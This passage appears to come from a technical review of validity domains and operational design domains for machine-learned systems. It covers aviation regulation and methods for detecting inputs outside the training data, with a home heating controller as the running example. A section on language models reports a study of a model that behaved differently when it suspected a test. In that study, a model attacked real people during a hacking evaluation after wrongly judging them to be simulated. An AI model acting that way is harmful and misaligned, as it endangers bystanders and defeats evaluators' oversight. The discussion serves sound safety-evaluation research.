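V is easily confused with two other sets. The operational design domain (ODD) is the written specification of the conditions in which a system is intended to work safely, and the other set is the conditions that the training data cover. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the same three sets for software that locates the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. It calls the inputs that a model gets right the "model scope".

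Suppose the installer's specification for the heating controller names a gas boiler as the only source of heat, a room temperature between 12 and 20 °C at six, and outdoor temperatures from −15 to 15 °C. In the training winter, the outdoor temperature never fell below −12 °C, and the room was never below 15 °C at six. The table gives the result of the one-hour rule on eight mornings, which cover every combination of the three sets when the tolerance is 0.5 °C. The outdoor temperature is 0 °C unless the table gives a different one.

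| Morning | Specified? | Sampled? | Shortfall at seven | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler, 17 °C indoors | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Boiler, 15.5 °C indoors after an early night | Yes | Yes | 1.2 °C | No |
| Boiler, 17 °C indoors, −15 °C outdoors | Yes | No | 0.3 °C | Yes |
| Boiler, 14 °C indoors after a weekend away | Yes | No | 2.6 °C | No |
| Boiler, 17 °C indoors, wood stove alight | No | Yes | None | Yes |
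| Heat pump, 17 °C indoors | No | Readings only | 2.5 °C | No |
| Boiler, 17 °C indoors, −18 °C outdoors | No | No | 0.45 °C | Yes |
| Heat pump, 17 °C indoors, −15 °C outdoors | No | No | 3.1 °C | No |

The model gets the morning after an early night wrong, even though the data cover that condition. The household switched the heating off earlier than usual, so the room had longer to cool. The records may contain dozens of such mornings, but collecting more would not help because a rule with one fixed lead time is too simple to use them.

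At −15 °C, by contrast, the rule still works even though it has no data from such a cold morning, because heat loss through the walls increases steadily with the cold and the boiler has power to spare. Someone who assumed the rule was valid only within the range of its data would switch the controller off unnecessarily.

The controller's readings are the same on the first morning in the table and the first heat-pump morning. The specification excludes the heat pump, but the controller cannot check for one because it does not measure what heats the house.

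Dario and colleagues had the same difficulty with their runway images. Their ODD requires that the runway has its usual markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, the whole runway is visible, and the weather is clear daylight. The cone consists of ranges for six numbers, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll angle of at most 10 degrees either way. The image data include the aircraft's position and attitude but not the weather, so the researchers could check only the cone. They later added artificial fog, blur and noise to their test images without changing the position data. Checking the cone cannot detect these changes, although the ODD explicitly excludes fog.

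Even the cone contained only 7,868 (64%) of the 12,212 synthetic images in a public dataset made for this task, and Dario and colleagues discarded the rest before training. Their diagram of the three sets shows the training distribution inside the ODD, because safety authorities recommend collecting data to match a specification written beforehand. They concede that in theory the two are unrelated, and the diagram was accurate for their own dataset only after they removed the images outside the cone.

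Dario and colleagues also had to choose how closely the detector's box around the runway must match the true box. The usual test counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5 of the area the two boxes cover together. They required 0.7 because a landing aircraft needs a more precise position. This stricter threshold narrows the model's scope even though the model is unchanged, because a box that scores 0.6 passes the usual test but fails theirs.

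A developer needs every condition in the ODD to lie in V. Training and test data are evidence for this but do not guarantee it. Dario and colleagues call the model scope purely theoretical because knowing it exactly would require the right answer for every possible input, so developers can only estimate it.

### Where the terms come from

Engineers who used neural networks in chemical plants needed to limit the inputs they tried. A program that optimises a process runs the model on many possible settings and picks the one with the best predicted result. If the model predicts a far better result for some setting than it would really give, the program is likely to pick that setting. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020) takes the term "validity domain" from a 1994 paper by Courrieu. He proposed using the convex hull of the training points, which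 is the smallest convex region that contains them all.

Schweidtmann and colleagues define the validity domain as the regions where the training data are dense enough, which is the sampled set in the terms used here. They argue that a data-driven model cannot be valid elsewhere without strong assumptions about the function it has learned. This is reasonable for a flexible neural network modelling a chemical reactor. In the boiler house, however, an engineer has good grounds for a strong assumption, because heat loss is nearly proportional to the temperature difference. The rule's success at −15 °C depends on this proportionality.

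They also point out that the hull can contain holes where there are no data, and conclude that staying inside it seems to be necessary for validity but not sufficient. If validity means low error, staying inside the hull is not strictly necessary either, as the −15 °C morning shows. It is still a sensible precaution when nobody knows how the model behaves outside its data.

Chemical regulators arrived at a similar idea. Toxicologists use statistical models to predict a substance's toxicity from its molecular structure, which can avoid the need for an animal test. A model trained on data without metal compounds may fail on them even if it works well for alcohols. In 2004 the OECD's member countries agreed on principles for using these models in regulation. Two of these are that a model should have a "defined domain of applicability", usually shortened to applicability domain, and a defined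 endpoint, meaning the particular toxic effect it predicts. The domain depends on the endpoint, just as a validity domain depends on the loss, because a model can be reliable for skin irritation but useless for cancer on the same molecule.

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from automated driving, where it usually refers to the operating conditions in which a system is designed to function, such as the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the speed. An ODD therefore describes what the manufacturer intends, and a manufacturer can intend a car to drive in rain without having shown that it can. The term has since spread to aviation, ships, trains and farm robots.

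Aviation researchers also changed how they write an ODD. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the scenario-based approach used in driving with one that starts from the data the learned component will process. A scenario might be driving at night in the rain, whereas a data-centric ODD would list quantities and the values each may take. A data-centric ODD is easier to compare with a training set, but it can include only the quantities someone thought to list.

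### Ranges, relations and an ODD for the boiler controller

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, describe an ODD as having two parts. The taxonomy lists the parameters and their ranges, such as the speed of a car or the altitude of an aircraft. The ontology describes the relations between parameters. A car's smallest turning radius depends on its speed, for example, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather and visibility. If X is the set of conditions within all the ranges and each relation Rᵢ takes the value 1 when a condition satisfies it, the permitted conditions are

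{ x ∈ X : R₁(x) = R₂(x) = … = R_r(x) = 1 }

An ODD that only lists a range for each variable allows every combination of values within those ranges, including the worst ones. In the boiler house, the one-hour rule brings a room at 16.2 °C to within 0.5 °C of the target when it is 0 °C outside, and does the same for a room at 17 °C when it is −15 °C outside. An ODD with ranges of 16.2 to 20 °C indoors and −15 to 15 °C outdoors would also allow a room at 16.2 °C when it is −15 °C outside, and that room would be 1.1 °C too cold at seven.

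The relation that prevents this follows from the box model. For a room at T₀ at six, a full output of Q_max kilowatts is enough if

Q_max ≥ 16.2 + 4.9 (17 − T₀) − 0.2 T_out

Each degree by which the room is colder at six requires almost 5 kW more, and each degree by which it is colder outside requires 0.2 kW more. The corresponding ODD for the one-hour rule could look like this:

| Parameter | Permitted values |
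|---|---|
| Task | 20 °C at seven, with a shortfall of at most 0.5 °C |
| Heat source | One gas boiler with radiators, and no other heating |
| Full output to the radiators, Q_max | 16 to 24 kW |
| Heat needed to warm the house by 1 °C | At most 5 kWh |
| Heat loss per degree of difference | At most 0.2 kW |
| Outdoor temperature, T_out | −15 to 15 °C |
| Room temperature at six, T₀ | 15 to 20 °C |
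| Thermostat | Away from radiators and draughts |
| Relation between output and temperatures | Q_max ≥ 16.2 + 4.9 (17 − T₀) − 0.2 T_out |
| Relation between boiler and hot water | If the boiler also heats water on demand, no showers or baths between six and seven |

The last relation is there because a combination boiler stops heating the rooms while it heats water. If the household showers for the first half hour on a 0 °C morning, a room that starts at 17 °C ends the hour 1.7 °C below the target.

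The heat-pump house fails the conditions for validity on both the type of heat source and its output. A condition on type alone would not have been enough, because Bennett and Elwell simulated only gas boilers and still found that a better-matched boiler left the rooms cooler on an unchanged schedule.

With the 20 kW boiler, this ODD no longer includes the morning after an early night, when the room is at 15.5 °C, because the rule would need 23.6 kW. The specification is now accurate, but the household has no controller on those mornings. A rule that varied its starting time could handle them. Narrowing the ODD and improving the model can both make the ODD fit inside V, but only improving the model makes the system more useful.

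Christensen and colleagues think that experts can often state the ranges but find the relations almost impossible to write down in advance when they depend on something as complex as the weather. They therefore derive the whole ODD from recorded data, with a method based on the distance to recorded points. This clearly helps with relations that nobody can write as a formula, but it also makes the ODD a description of the data, so it can no longer reveal what the data lack. If a customer needs the system to work at −15 °C and nobody recorded data at that temperature, an ODD written by hand would show the gap.

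In the records of a single house, the heat source never varies. A method that learns an ODD from those records finds ranges for the temperatures, but it can't learn from them that boiler output should also be a parameter, so someone who knows that it matters has to add it.

Christensen and colleagues' formal definition of an ODD does include the system's response, as a function that gives the output for each condition, with some random noise, alongside the ranges and relations. Two ODDs count as similar if they produce the same set of outputs, ignoring negligible sets of inputs. The two example houses would fail this test even if their written ranges were identical. For rooms between 15 and 20 °C and outdoor temperatures between −15 and 15 °C, an hour at full power never leaves the boiler house below 17.7 °C, but it can leave the heat-pump house at 15 °C. The test is crude because it does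 not compare which input led to which output. Two houses could pass it by reaching the same range of temperatures from different starting points. Christensen and colleagues leave a comparison of output distributions to later work.

### What the European aviation regulator asks for

The most detailed official guidance on this subject is a concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Issue 02, from March 2024, specifies conditions at two levels. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole system, and the ODD covers its learned component. In the heating example, the OD would apply to the home's whole heating system and the ODD to the rule that picks the starting time.

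The ODD is usually more detailed than the OD. It can include properties of the sensors, such as the contrast of a camera or the blur caused by vibration, which is why the position of the thermostat belongs in the ODD above. Its ranges can also be narrower, because EASA allows a developer to limit the learned component to the conditions in which it performs well enough, for example by excluding some of the weather in which the aircraft flies. Something other than the model then has to handle the excluded weather. In exceptional cases, a range can be wider than in the OD if the extra data improve the model.

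In its objectives, EASA asks developers to define the OD, derive the ODD's parameters from it, and collect matching data. Experts in the system and in machine learning should then review whether the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete. The requirements for the learned component should also include monitoring the ODD, detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and monitoring performance. These three checks correspond respectively to the specified set, the sampled set and the validity domain, and EASA apparently does not consider any of them a substitute for the others.

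According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the learned part, and defining the OD and ODD remains a key difficulty. The expert review can also miss changes that the experts didn't think to list. For example, a reviewer who had worked only with boilers could approve an ODD for the heating controller that omitted the heat source.

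Issue 02 applies to models frozen at approval and excludes reinforcement learning, the method used for many of the heating controllers in the previous section. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built from explicit rules and logic) and forms of automation in which the user may be absent. The agency accepted comments until 12 August.

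EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a response to the European Union's AI Act that contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

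A paper by EASA (2026) for a conference of aviation authorities summarizes the evidence the agency wants from developers. They should be able to show that the system performs its function safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain". Authorities might ask where the boundaries of that domain are, what the system should not be used for, and whether the tests covered abnormal conditions and edge cases as well as normal ones. The question about unsuitable uses would also be useful to ask the maker of a heating controller, because the answer could be "a house with a heat pump", which a list of temperature ranges would not show.

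### Language models and agents

A language model takes almost any text as input, so an engineer cannot write its ODD as a table of ranges. The engineer can specify some things, such as the languages a chatbot supports, the length of a prompt, the subjects it may discuss and the tools it may use. EASA's concept paper allows for parameters defined by their meaning, because images raise a similar problem. But these parameters are of little help in identifying which inputs a language model handles correctly. The model may answer one request correctly and another wrongly even if they differ in only one word and have the same language, length and subject.

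The definition of V still applies in principle. Each prompt has an expected loss, and V contains the prompts for which that loss is small enough. In practice, people often disagree about the loss. Unlike a factual question, a request for advice has no right answer, so a person or another model has to judge the reply, and a different judge can produce a different validity domain.

What developers actually have is a set of evaluations, collections of test prompts or tasks with a way to score the results. If r(x) is the expected loss on prompt x, an evaluation estimates

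Σ P_eval(x) r(x)

whereas users experience

Σ P_deploy(x) r(x)

A model's average loss on test prompts matches its average loss on real prompts if the two sets of prompts have the same distribution, or at least differ only in ways that do not affect the loss. Even then, a developer cannot tell from a failure rate of 1% over a thousand prompts which kinds of request the model fails on, and so cannot use that rate to list permitted inputs.

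For an agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software, the plant is the surrounding computer systems. A command that deletes old files is harmless in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. In a company's live system, responding to the same instruction with the same command can destroy needed records. If the two environments look the same to the agent, this is a concept shift, like the move from boiler to heat pump. If they look different, the agent may also behave differently, and the sandbox results are then evidence only about inputs that look like a sandbox.

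A language model, unlike a heating controller, may infer from its inputs that it is being tested, which makes the test results harder to interpret. Suppose a model infers that it might be in a test in 900 of 1,000 independent cases, and does nothing harmful in any of the 1,000. If all the cases are equally informative about deployment, the true rate of harmful behaviour is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If only the 100 cases without that inference are informative, the upper bound rises to about 3%. The 3% bound would be too pessimistic if the inference doesn't affect the model's behaviour, or if it is just as common in real use. Either assumption needs evidence from real use, which the evaluation was supposed to replace.

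A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated an incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task through software they depended on. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulation, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was more pronounced in Mythos 5.

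Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Harmful behaviour can carry over to deployment whenever the model mistakes real people for simulated ones, as it did in July. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because if the suspicion made the model more careful, it may act differently once the suspicion is gone.

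## Estimating the validity domain from training data

A developer can rarely measure a model's error for every possible input, but always has the training data. The methods in this section draw a boundary around those data and accept the model's output only for inputs inside it. They therefore estimate the sampled set, which is a good substitute for the validity domain only if the model is accurate where it has training data and inaccurate elsewhere.

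Suppose the controller in the boiler house also records the supply temperature, which is the temperature of the water going to the radiators. The boiler supplies 70 °C water when it is −10 °C outside and 35 °C water when it is 15 °C outside, and follows a straight line in between:

T_supply = 56 − 1.4 T_out

Heat pumps are more efficient with cooler water, and the one in the new house supplies water at 35 °C even when it is −10 °C outside. The method can detect the new heat source from this water temperature if it considers it together with the weather.

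### Separate ranges and convex hulls

The simplest boundary gives each variable its own range. An input x is inside if, for every variable j,

minᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxᵢ xᵢⱼ

where xᵢ is the i-th training record. A check takes only two comparisons per variable. The heat pump passes it, because the records include both −10 °C weather and 35 °C water, though never on the same day. If the boiler's water strays by up to 2 °C from the line, the records fill only about a tenth of the rectangle that the two ranges enclose.

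According to Schweidtmann and colleagues, most earlier work on optimising with data-driven models limited each input to its own range. They consider this practical when the data come from a dense grid of simulations, but records from a working plant rarely fill the whole rectangle that these ranges define. An optimiser may then pick a point in a corner with no data. In *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021), separate ranges let the optimiser move into an area without training data. In an earlier version of the same work, which had no convex hull constraint, the optimiser selected an engine with negative predicted emissions.

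The convex hull can be written as the set of all weighted averages of the training records:

{ Σᵢ λᵢ xᵢ : λᵢ ≥ 0, Σᵢ λᵢ = 1 }

The heat pump's reading is outside this set. No record is colder than −10 °C, so a weighted average of the records can equal −10 °C only if all its weight is on records from −10 °C, where the water is at about 70 °C.

A computer can check whether a point lies in the hull by solving a linear programming problem to find suitable weights λᵢ. An optimiser may instead need the hull's surface as a list of inequalities, and for N records with d variables this list can grow roughly as N^(d/2). *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) describes a method that avoids this problem by starting with a few records and adding others only as needed. The method's solving time hardly depends on the number of records.

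A hull cannot represent gaps in the data. If the boiler also sends 70 °C water to a hot-water cylinder all year, the records lie on two lines that meet at −10 °C, and the hull fills the triangle between them. It includes 60 °C water on a 10 °C day, although the boiler only supplied 42 °C or 70 °C water in that weather.

### Why hulls fail in many dimensions

With many inputs, a convex hull instead excludes almost every new point. A point is outside the hull if its value on some weighted combination of the inputs is more extreme than that of every training record, and each added input allows more combinations.

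Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. For large d, a new point is almost certainly inside the hull of N earlier points if N is above

2^(d/2) / d

and almost certainly outside if N is below it. A heating model that uses the last 24 hours of outdoor temperature at quarter-hour intervals has 96 inputs, for which the formula gives about three trillion records. It does not help that neighbouring readings are strongly correlated, because stretching or squeezing the data does not change which points are inside the hull. The requirement falls only if some readings are exact linear combinations of others.

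The researchers also tested three image collections. They converted each image to 512 numbers and selected some of these at random. With 10 numbers per image, 81% to 95% of the test images were inside the hull of the training images, but with 30 numbers, 0% to 22% were. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the hull based on 30 numbers would have excluded at least 78% of familiar inputs.

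Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of accuracy, since successful models almost always operate outside the hull. *Predicting Critical Heat Flux with Uncertainty Quantification and Domain Generalization* (2024) reports a similar result for models of boiling, although only 151 of its 2,458 test points were outside the hull. The mean error was somewhat higher for those points but was below 12% in both groups, and the largest errors occurred inside the hull.

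### Distance to the nearest records

Another approach is to measure how far an input is from the records closest to it:

D(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ ‖x − x₍ⱼ₎‖, j = 1, …, k

Here x₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th nearest record. The variables need a common scale, so developers usually divide each one by its standard deviation. For 26 boiler records, one for each whole degree from −10 to 15 °C and all exactly on the line, the standard deviations are 7.5 °C for the weather and 10.5 °C for the water. On this scale, neighbouring records are 0.19 apart. The heat pump's reading is 2.36 from its nearest records, which come from days at 2 and 3 °C.

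In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) use the distance to the nearest training record to decide where an environmental map is reliable. They divide this distance by the average distance between training records, which gives the heat pump an index of 1.39. They then calculate the same index for each training record, using only records outside its cross-validation fold (the group held back together when the model is tested), and recommend the 95th percentile of these values as the cutoff. In 972 simulated mapping tasks, the average error within the cutoff closely matched the cross-validation error, and the error beyond it was considerably higher.

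If each boiler record is its own fold, the cutoff is 0.11. This excludes the heat pump. It also excludes the old boiler on a −15 °C morning, when its water is at 77 °C and the index is 0.56, even though the one-hour rule still works then.

Meyer and Pebesma also multiply each variable by its importance in the trained model, so that irrelevant variables have little effect on the distance. In the boiler house, this weighting could leave the heat pump undetected. The water temperature there follows from the weather, so a model needs only one of the two. If it uses only the weather, the water temperature has a weight of zero, and the heat pump's reading at −10 °C is at a distance of zero from a training record.

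The nearest record may also be a fluke. If a faulty sensor once logged 36 °C water at −10 °C, the heat pump seems close to the training data when k is 1, but its average distance is still about 1.9 when k is 5. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) addresses this by also counting the training records near each new point. Either way, a simple check has to compare the input with all N records, though search trees make this faster when there are few variables.

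### One-class support vector machines

A one-class support vector machine learns a curved boundary from familiar examples alone. An input is inside if

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ ≥ 0

The exponential is a kernel, a measure of similarity that equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. Training sets the weights aᵢ, which add up to 1, and the threshold ρ. A check uses only the records with positive weights, which are called support vectors. The developer also chooses ν, an upper limit on the share of training records left outside and a lower limit on the share that become support vectors.

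The kernel width depends on γ. The table shows its effect on the similarity between a new reading and its nearest boiler record.

| γ | Boiler at 0.5 °C outside, halfway between two records | Heat pump at −10 °C outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0 |

A very large γ causes overfitting because each record is similar only to itself. Training minimises ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ exp(−γ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²), which then reduces to ½ Σᵢ aᵢ² and is smallest when all records have equal weights. Every record becomes a support vector, and the boundary breaks up into small separate regions that exclude ordinary days between the records.

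When γ is very small, exp(−γr²) is close to 1 − γr². Substituting this into f gives

f(x) ≈ constant − γ‖x − c‖², where c = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ

The boundary is then a circle around c, or a sphere if there are more than two variables, which is too simple for most data. For the boiler records, c is at an outdoor temperature of 2.5 °C and a water temperature of 52.5 °C. The heat pump's reading is exactly as far from c as the coldest and mildest records are, so any circle around c that includes those records also includes the heat pump's reading.

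A large γ therefore overfits and a small one underfits. Schweidtmann and colleagues reverse these effects in their text, but their tuning procedure is consistent with the formula. They lower γ step by step until the number of support vectors no longer falls much.

### Keeping an optimiser inside the boundary

To save gas, a heating controller that uses MPC might set the boiler water to 35 °C on a −10 °C day. Its model has no training data for that combination and may predict a warm room. Schweidtmann and colleagues prevent such choices by adding the validity domain's boundary to the optimisation problem as a constraint, which limits the optimiser to inputs with f(x) ≥ 0, or to inputs inside the hull if they use one.

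The method trains a one-class machine if the data has holes or separate clusters, and otherwise uses the hull. The test for these features can be pictured as growing a disc around each record and joining records when their discs meet. Gaps that stay open over a wide range of disc sizes count as real features of the data.

The researchers tested both boundaries on eight two-dimensional data sets. For each set, they trained a neural network to approximate a known function, used an optimiser to find the lowest predicted value, and compared it with the true value at that point.

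| Shape of the data | Hole or clusters found? | Error with hull | Error with one-class machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | No | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | Yes | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | No | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | Yes | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | Yes | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | Yes | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | No | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The largest error is on the banana, where the selection rule picks the hull. A banana has neither a hole nor separate parts, but its hull includes the empty space inside the curve. Schweidtmann and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect every non-convex shape. The rule also picks the hull for the first box, where noise in the data contributed to an error of 2.14. Using the one-class machine on all eight sets would have been better than following the rule.

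The hull was faster, but only by a fraction of a second. With the researchers' own solver, each problem took 0.05 to 0.11 seconds with a hull and 0.19 to 0.75 seconds with a one-class machine. The one-class machine was this fast only when the solver searched over the model's inputs alone. When the solver also searched over every intermediate quantity in the formulas, it took at least 583 times as long.

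They also applied the method to about 10,000 records from a sulphur recovery unit in Italy, using a model with 20 inputs. The test found holes and a separate cluster in the data, and the optimiser took 0.33 seconds to choose an air flow. They had no physical model of the plant, so they could not check how well the controller would have run it.

Other boundaries can serve the same purpose. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (2022) mentions replacing a strict limit with a penalty that grows with distance from the data. In tests reported in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022), isolation forests gave the best solutions in the least time. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest.

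A strict constraint also limits what a controller can improve. At −10 °C it allows only water at about 70 °C, so the controller has to copy the old boiler settings. At −12 °C, no water temperature is inside the hull. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) also restricts its search to the hull of the sampled points, and notes that the restricted problem may have no solution.

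### Kernel affinity

Christensen and colleagues, who derive an ODD from recorded data, give every record its own kernel:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The matrix Σᵢ controls how quickly αᵢ falls with distance in each variable. The affinity of an input to the whole data set is

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two records each have an αᵢ of 0.5, the affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. More records nearby raise the affinity, but it never exceeds 1. An input counts as inside the ODD if its affinity α(x) is at least a threshold ζ.

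The method sets the kernel widths from the data, using the median distance between nearest neighbours as the overall scale. Records with close neighbours get kernels wide enough to cover the gaps between them, and isolated records get narrow ones. The method removes duplicates first, because repeated readings would distort the widths. The default settings give the following affinities for the 26 boiler records.

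| New reading | Affinity |
|---|---|
| Boiler, 0.5 °C outside, 55.3 °C water | 0.999 |
| Boiler, −11 °C outside, 71.4 °C water | 0.82 |
| Boiler, −15 °C outside, 77 °C water | 0.0004 |
| Heat pump, −10 °C outside, 35 °C water | Below 10⁻²⁰ |

The gradual fall leaves room for a warning level before the boundary itself.

A developer may also have examples of conditions that the ODD must exclude. If the affinity at any of them exceeds a set limit, the method repeatedly narrows the kernel that contributes most until every example is below the limit. This does not guarantee that the ODD excludes unsafe conditions for which there is no example.

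The researchers compared the method, called autoSAFE, with six others on artificial regions. They scored each by the area under its precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of admitted points that belong to the region, and recall is the share of the region's points that are admitted. On the four two-dimensional shapes, autoSAFE never scored highest but was always within 0.016 of the best method. Its main advantage is that the same records always produce the same boundary, whatever their order, which makes it easier to audit.

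The one-class machine scored only 0.34 on a banana shape in this comparison, although Schweidtmann and colleagues used one successfully on a banana shape of their own. The different tuning procedures are a likely reason. The kernel method is also sensitive to its settings. In a five-dimensional test with a fixed threshold of 0.5, it accepted 86.4% of the points outside the region, because the useful thresholds were very close to 1.

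### A threshold with a chosen false-exclusion rate

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from data. The developer holds back some familiar records, builds the boundary from the rest, and calculates the affinity of each held-back record. With 99 held-back records and a permitted false-exclusion rate of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest affinity. A new record from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 10%.

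In general, for n held-back records and a permitted rate ε, the threshold is the k-th lowest affinity, where

k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋

A false exclusion rate of 1% requires at least 99 held-back records. At that rate, a controller that checks its inputs every 15 minutes will wrongly exclude about one input a day.

The same procedure works for distances or any other novelty score. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) gives the usual form, for scores V that are higher for stranger inputs:

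p = (1 + number of held-back records with Vᵢ ≥ V_new) / (n + 1)

An input is flagged if p is at most ε. As *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains, the guarantee requires that the held-back records are not used to fit the score and are exchangeable with the new input, meaning that their order carries no information. If an owner calibrates the boundary in October and uses it in January, exchangeability fails, and the boundary may wrongly exclude far more inputs than planned.

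Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular installation may have a higher false-alarm rate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) offers a stronger guarantee that holds with high probability for the calibration set in use, but the method detects fewer outliers on average. Holding back data for calibration also leaves fewer records for building the boundary.

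The guarantee covers only familiar inputs, so a boundary that admitted every input would satisfy it. A boundary can also meet the overall rate while missing an unusual combination, such as a water temperature of 35 °C that would be normal in mild weather but is unusual in the current weather. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) develops p-values for such conditional novelties, which are observations that are unusual given the values of other variables.

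### Results for aircraft collision avoidance

Christensen and colleagues tested their method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They had 622,110 records for the part that advises on vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the part that advises on horizontal manoeuvres. Each part had a known operational design domain (ODD).

In one experiment with the vertical system, the researchers defined an off-limits region with less than about 90 metres of vertical separation and at most eight seconds to the closest approach. They built the boundary from records outside this region and tested it on points inside. The convex hull wrongly admitted 54.7% of these points, and the kernel method admitted 4.2%. After the researchers gave the kernel method examples from the off-limits region, it admitted 0.55%. That last test used new points from a region the examples covered well, so it does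 not show how the method would treat an unsafe region nobody had recorded.

They then compared the full boundaries with the known ODDs, using a million test points for each system and a permitted false-exclusion rate of 10%. Over 99% of the admitted points belonged to the known ODD. But the boundaries also excluded about 41% of the test points that belonged for the vertical system (recall 0.59) and about 54% for the horizontal one (recall 0.46).

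This is consistent with the 10% limit, which applies to new records that resemble the old ones. Many of the test points, however, were spread evenly over the permitted ranges, including large areas that the recorded flights never reached. Lowering the threshold almost to zero raised recall only to 0.63 and 0.66. A better threshold could not solve the problem because there was no data for those areas.

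The experiments took 11 to 14 hours each on a powerful desktop computer. A basic implementation compares every pair of records to build the boundary, and each later check compares the input with every record. A smaller set may be enough, since two random samples of 5,000 vertical records gave almost the same precision and overlap with the known ODD as the full set.

Christensen and colleagues stress that their method finds where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. The boundary therefore includes unsafe conditions that are in the records and excludes safe ones that are not. In the boiler house, it would wrongly include the mornings after an early night and exclude the −15 °C morning.

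### Setting the boundary by the model's own error

Information about the model's errors can correct some of these mistakes. In *Identifying the validity domain of machine learning models in building energy systems*, Rätz, Henkel and colleagues (2024) calibrate novelty detectors to each model, so two models trained on the same data can have different boundaries. They compared 15 detectors in a benchmark and tested five on building energy systems, first with two variables, so the results were easy to plot, and then with more. They report that the method worked well and could approximate the validity domain.

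Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, set out a version of this calibration for models of material properties. They estimate the density of the training data with kernels and convert it to a dissimilarity between 0 and 1:

d(x) = 1 − density(x) / highest density at any training record

To choose the cutoff on d, they repeatedly hold back part of the data, including groups unlike the rest. They label each prediction on the held-back data good if it is more accurate than always predicting the average, and bad otherwise. The cutoff is the value of d that best separates the two labels. This standard would be too lenient for a heating controller, because in a room between 17 and 20 °C a constant prediction of 18.5 °C is never off by more than 1.5 °C. An engineer could instead use the tolerance ε from the definition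 of the validity domain.

When Schultz and colleagues grouped predictions by dissimilarity and labelled each group as good or bad, the cutoff separated the two kinds perfectly in 16 of 20 combinations of data set and model. It was less reliable for single predictions. For a random forest that predicted properties of superconductors, the cutoff excluded none of the held-back predictions, although only 62% of them were good.

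*Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) also uses a density boundary and gives its rate of wrongly admitted points as 0.64%, apparently of all points. The boundary correctly excluded another 9.4%, so it admitted about one in sixteen of the points it should have excluded.

In the boiler house, an engineer could train the model without the coldest days and then test it on them. If it was still accurate 5 °C below its coldest training day, a cutoff of 0.94 on the scaled distance would be justified, and the −15 °C morning would be inside the boundary. But the same cutoff would also admit 56 °C water at −10 °C, a combination that the test on cold days does not cover. Using a single cutoff means assuming that errors grow equally fast in every direction. The calibration also relies on outcomes from the old house,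 so it cannot account for equipment that responds differently to the same inputs.

### Bringing a new climate back inside the boundary

A new setting sometimes falls outside the estimated validity domain only because of how the model's inputs are expressed. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, trained neural networks to predict how clouds and other small-scale processes heat and moisten the air. The training data came from a simulated ocean-covered planet, and the test data from the same planet with a surface 8 °C warmer.

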